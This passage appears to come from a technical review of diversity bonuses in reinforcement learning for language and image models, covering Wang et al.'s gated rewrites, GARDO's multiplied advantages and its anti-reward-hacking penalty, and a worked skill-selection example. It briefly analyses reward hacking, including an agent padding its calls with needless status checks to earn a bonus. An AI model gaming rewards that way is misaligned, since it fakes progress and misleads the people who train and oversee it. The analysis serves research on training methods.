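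Wang and colleagues found that training with the rewrites raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score on mathematical tests from 18.90 to 21.12. Without the diversity bonus, the score after training was 20.18. With a softer version of the gate, it was 19.52, and the share of valid rewrites fell from 75.0 to 71.6 percent.

The gate seems to matter more here than the bonus, but the gate also controlled a reward for text the original model would be likely to write, so the loss may have come partly from that reward. The team also did not compare the judge's decisions with human ones, and a judge that checks for sound reasoning might still accept an irrelevant problem with a correct solution.

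### Multiplying the advantage

A diversity measure can also change the size of an existing advantage instead of adding a separate reward. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, do this for models that generate images from text. For each prompt, the model produces 24 images, and a vision model turns each one into a vector. The diversity of an image is its distance from its nearest neighbour:

$$d_i = \min_{j \ne i} \big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big), \qquad A_i' = \begin{cases} A_i\, d_i & \text{if } A_i > 0 \\ A_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

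Suppose three images each have an advantage of +1. Two are near copies with d = 0.05, and the third has d = 0.30. Their advantages become 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30, so training favours the third image six times as strongly as either of the others. A poor image with an advantage of −1 keeps that advantage, however unusual it is.

The distance to the nearest neighbour also reveals duplicates that an average distance can hide. If all images earn the same reward, their advantages are zero, and multiplying them by a diversity score keeps them at zero. The model therefore can't train on diversity alone, which can happen when diversity is added as a bonus.

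Taken literally, the formula shrinks almost every positive advantage, although the paper describes this step as amplifying the advantages of varied images. The shrinking happens because images for the same prompt are usually much less than 1 apart. If the paper's diversity score is in percent, the average distance for the untrained model was only 0.22. Unless the software rescales the advantages, bad images will count for more in training than good ones.

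GARDO also uses a selective KL penalty against reward hacking. It compares each image's rank under the training reward with its rank under two other reward models, then penalises the roughly 10 percent of images that do suspiciously well on the training reward. The table separates the penalty from the diversity term, using two training rewards. One checks whether the right objects appear in the right number and place, and the other whether the image contains the requested text. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that the training did not use.

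| Training | Training reward | Diversity | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: before training | 0.63 | 21.84 | 9.70 |
| Objects: GRPO | 0.95 | 15.60 | 6.73 |
| Objects: GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 19.98 | 8.61 |
| Objects: full GARDO | 0.95 | 24.95 | 9.27 |
| Text: before training | 0.58 | 21.84 | 9.70 |
| Text: GRPO | 0.93 | 18.15 | 8.11 |
| Text: GARDO without the diversity term | 0.91 | 19.89 | 9.22 |
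| Text: full GARDO | 0.92 | 21.60 | 9.75 |

The diversity term increased variety in both cases without lowering the training reward, and the images scored better on HPSv3. On the object task, the other parts of GARDO had already recovered more of the lost quality than the diversity term did. The final score was still below the untrained model's. The diversity score uses the same vision model as the training, so it partly measures what the training rewarded.

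He and colleagues chose multiplication because a bonus added to the main reward needs careful balancing against it. They did not compare the two versions, so the ablation shows that the term helps but not that multiplying works better than adding.

### From varied answers to varied skills

None of these experiments rewards variety in the choice of a named tool or skill, and none tests a diversity bonus on a selector that tends to choose a trivial action. Hu and colleagues leave multi-turn tasks for future work. The city experiment is the closest to skill selection because the model picked one name from many, but every city was an acceptable answer and the prompt never changed.

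In the invented example of the status check, the search and the writing step, suppose each attempt chooses one skill. It earns that skill's rate of reported success, plus a weight w times the share of other attempts that chose a different skill. Ignoring GRPO's normalisation, the selector settles on a mix in which all the skills it still uses earn the same total.

| Weight w | Status check | Search | Writing | True value |
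|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 15% | 0% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 63% | 28% | 8% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 48% | 31% | 21% | 0.35 |
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.47 |

With a bonus for varied outputs, as with an entropy bonus, the selector still picks the status check most often until the bonus is weighted so heavily that the selector chooses at random. The bonus also rewards variety within one situation whether or not the choices fit that situation, which is the same weakness that causes template collapse.

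The rule for removing skills from a library can work against variety. When the strategy library of Shi and colleagues is full, the software removes the strategy with the lowest value of U(s) · log n(s), where U(s) is its running success score and n(s) is the number of times the agent has selected it. A strategy with a score of 0.95 that the agent has selected once gets 0.95 × log 1 = 0, while one with a score of 0.5 that it has selected ten times gets 1.15, so the software removes the promising but barely tested strategy first. A diversity bonus for the selector couldn't bring that strategy back, because the bonus can only reward choices that are still available.

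Gating would improve on the bonus in the table, as long as it depends on the finished work and not on the call's own report. An agent that only reviews an empty deck would then never earn the bonus. But the agent could still add status checks as padding. Suppose three attempts all produce a good deck. Two search and then write, while the third searches, checks the status and then writes. If the bonus compares the sequences of calls, the third attempt earns a larger bonus than the other two. When the bonus is the only difference in reward, GRPO gives the third attempt an advantage of +1.41 and the others −0.71, whatever the weight of the bonus.

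GARDO's rule would give all three attempts an advantage of zero, so the needless status check would not be rewarded. If a fourth attempt failed, though, the three successful ones would start with equal positive advantages. GARDO would then multiply the advantages of the two identical attempts by zero, and only the attempt with the status check would keep any of its advantage.
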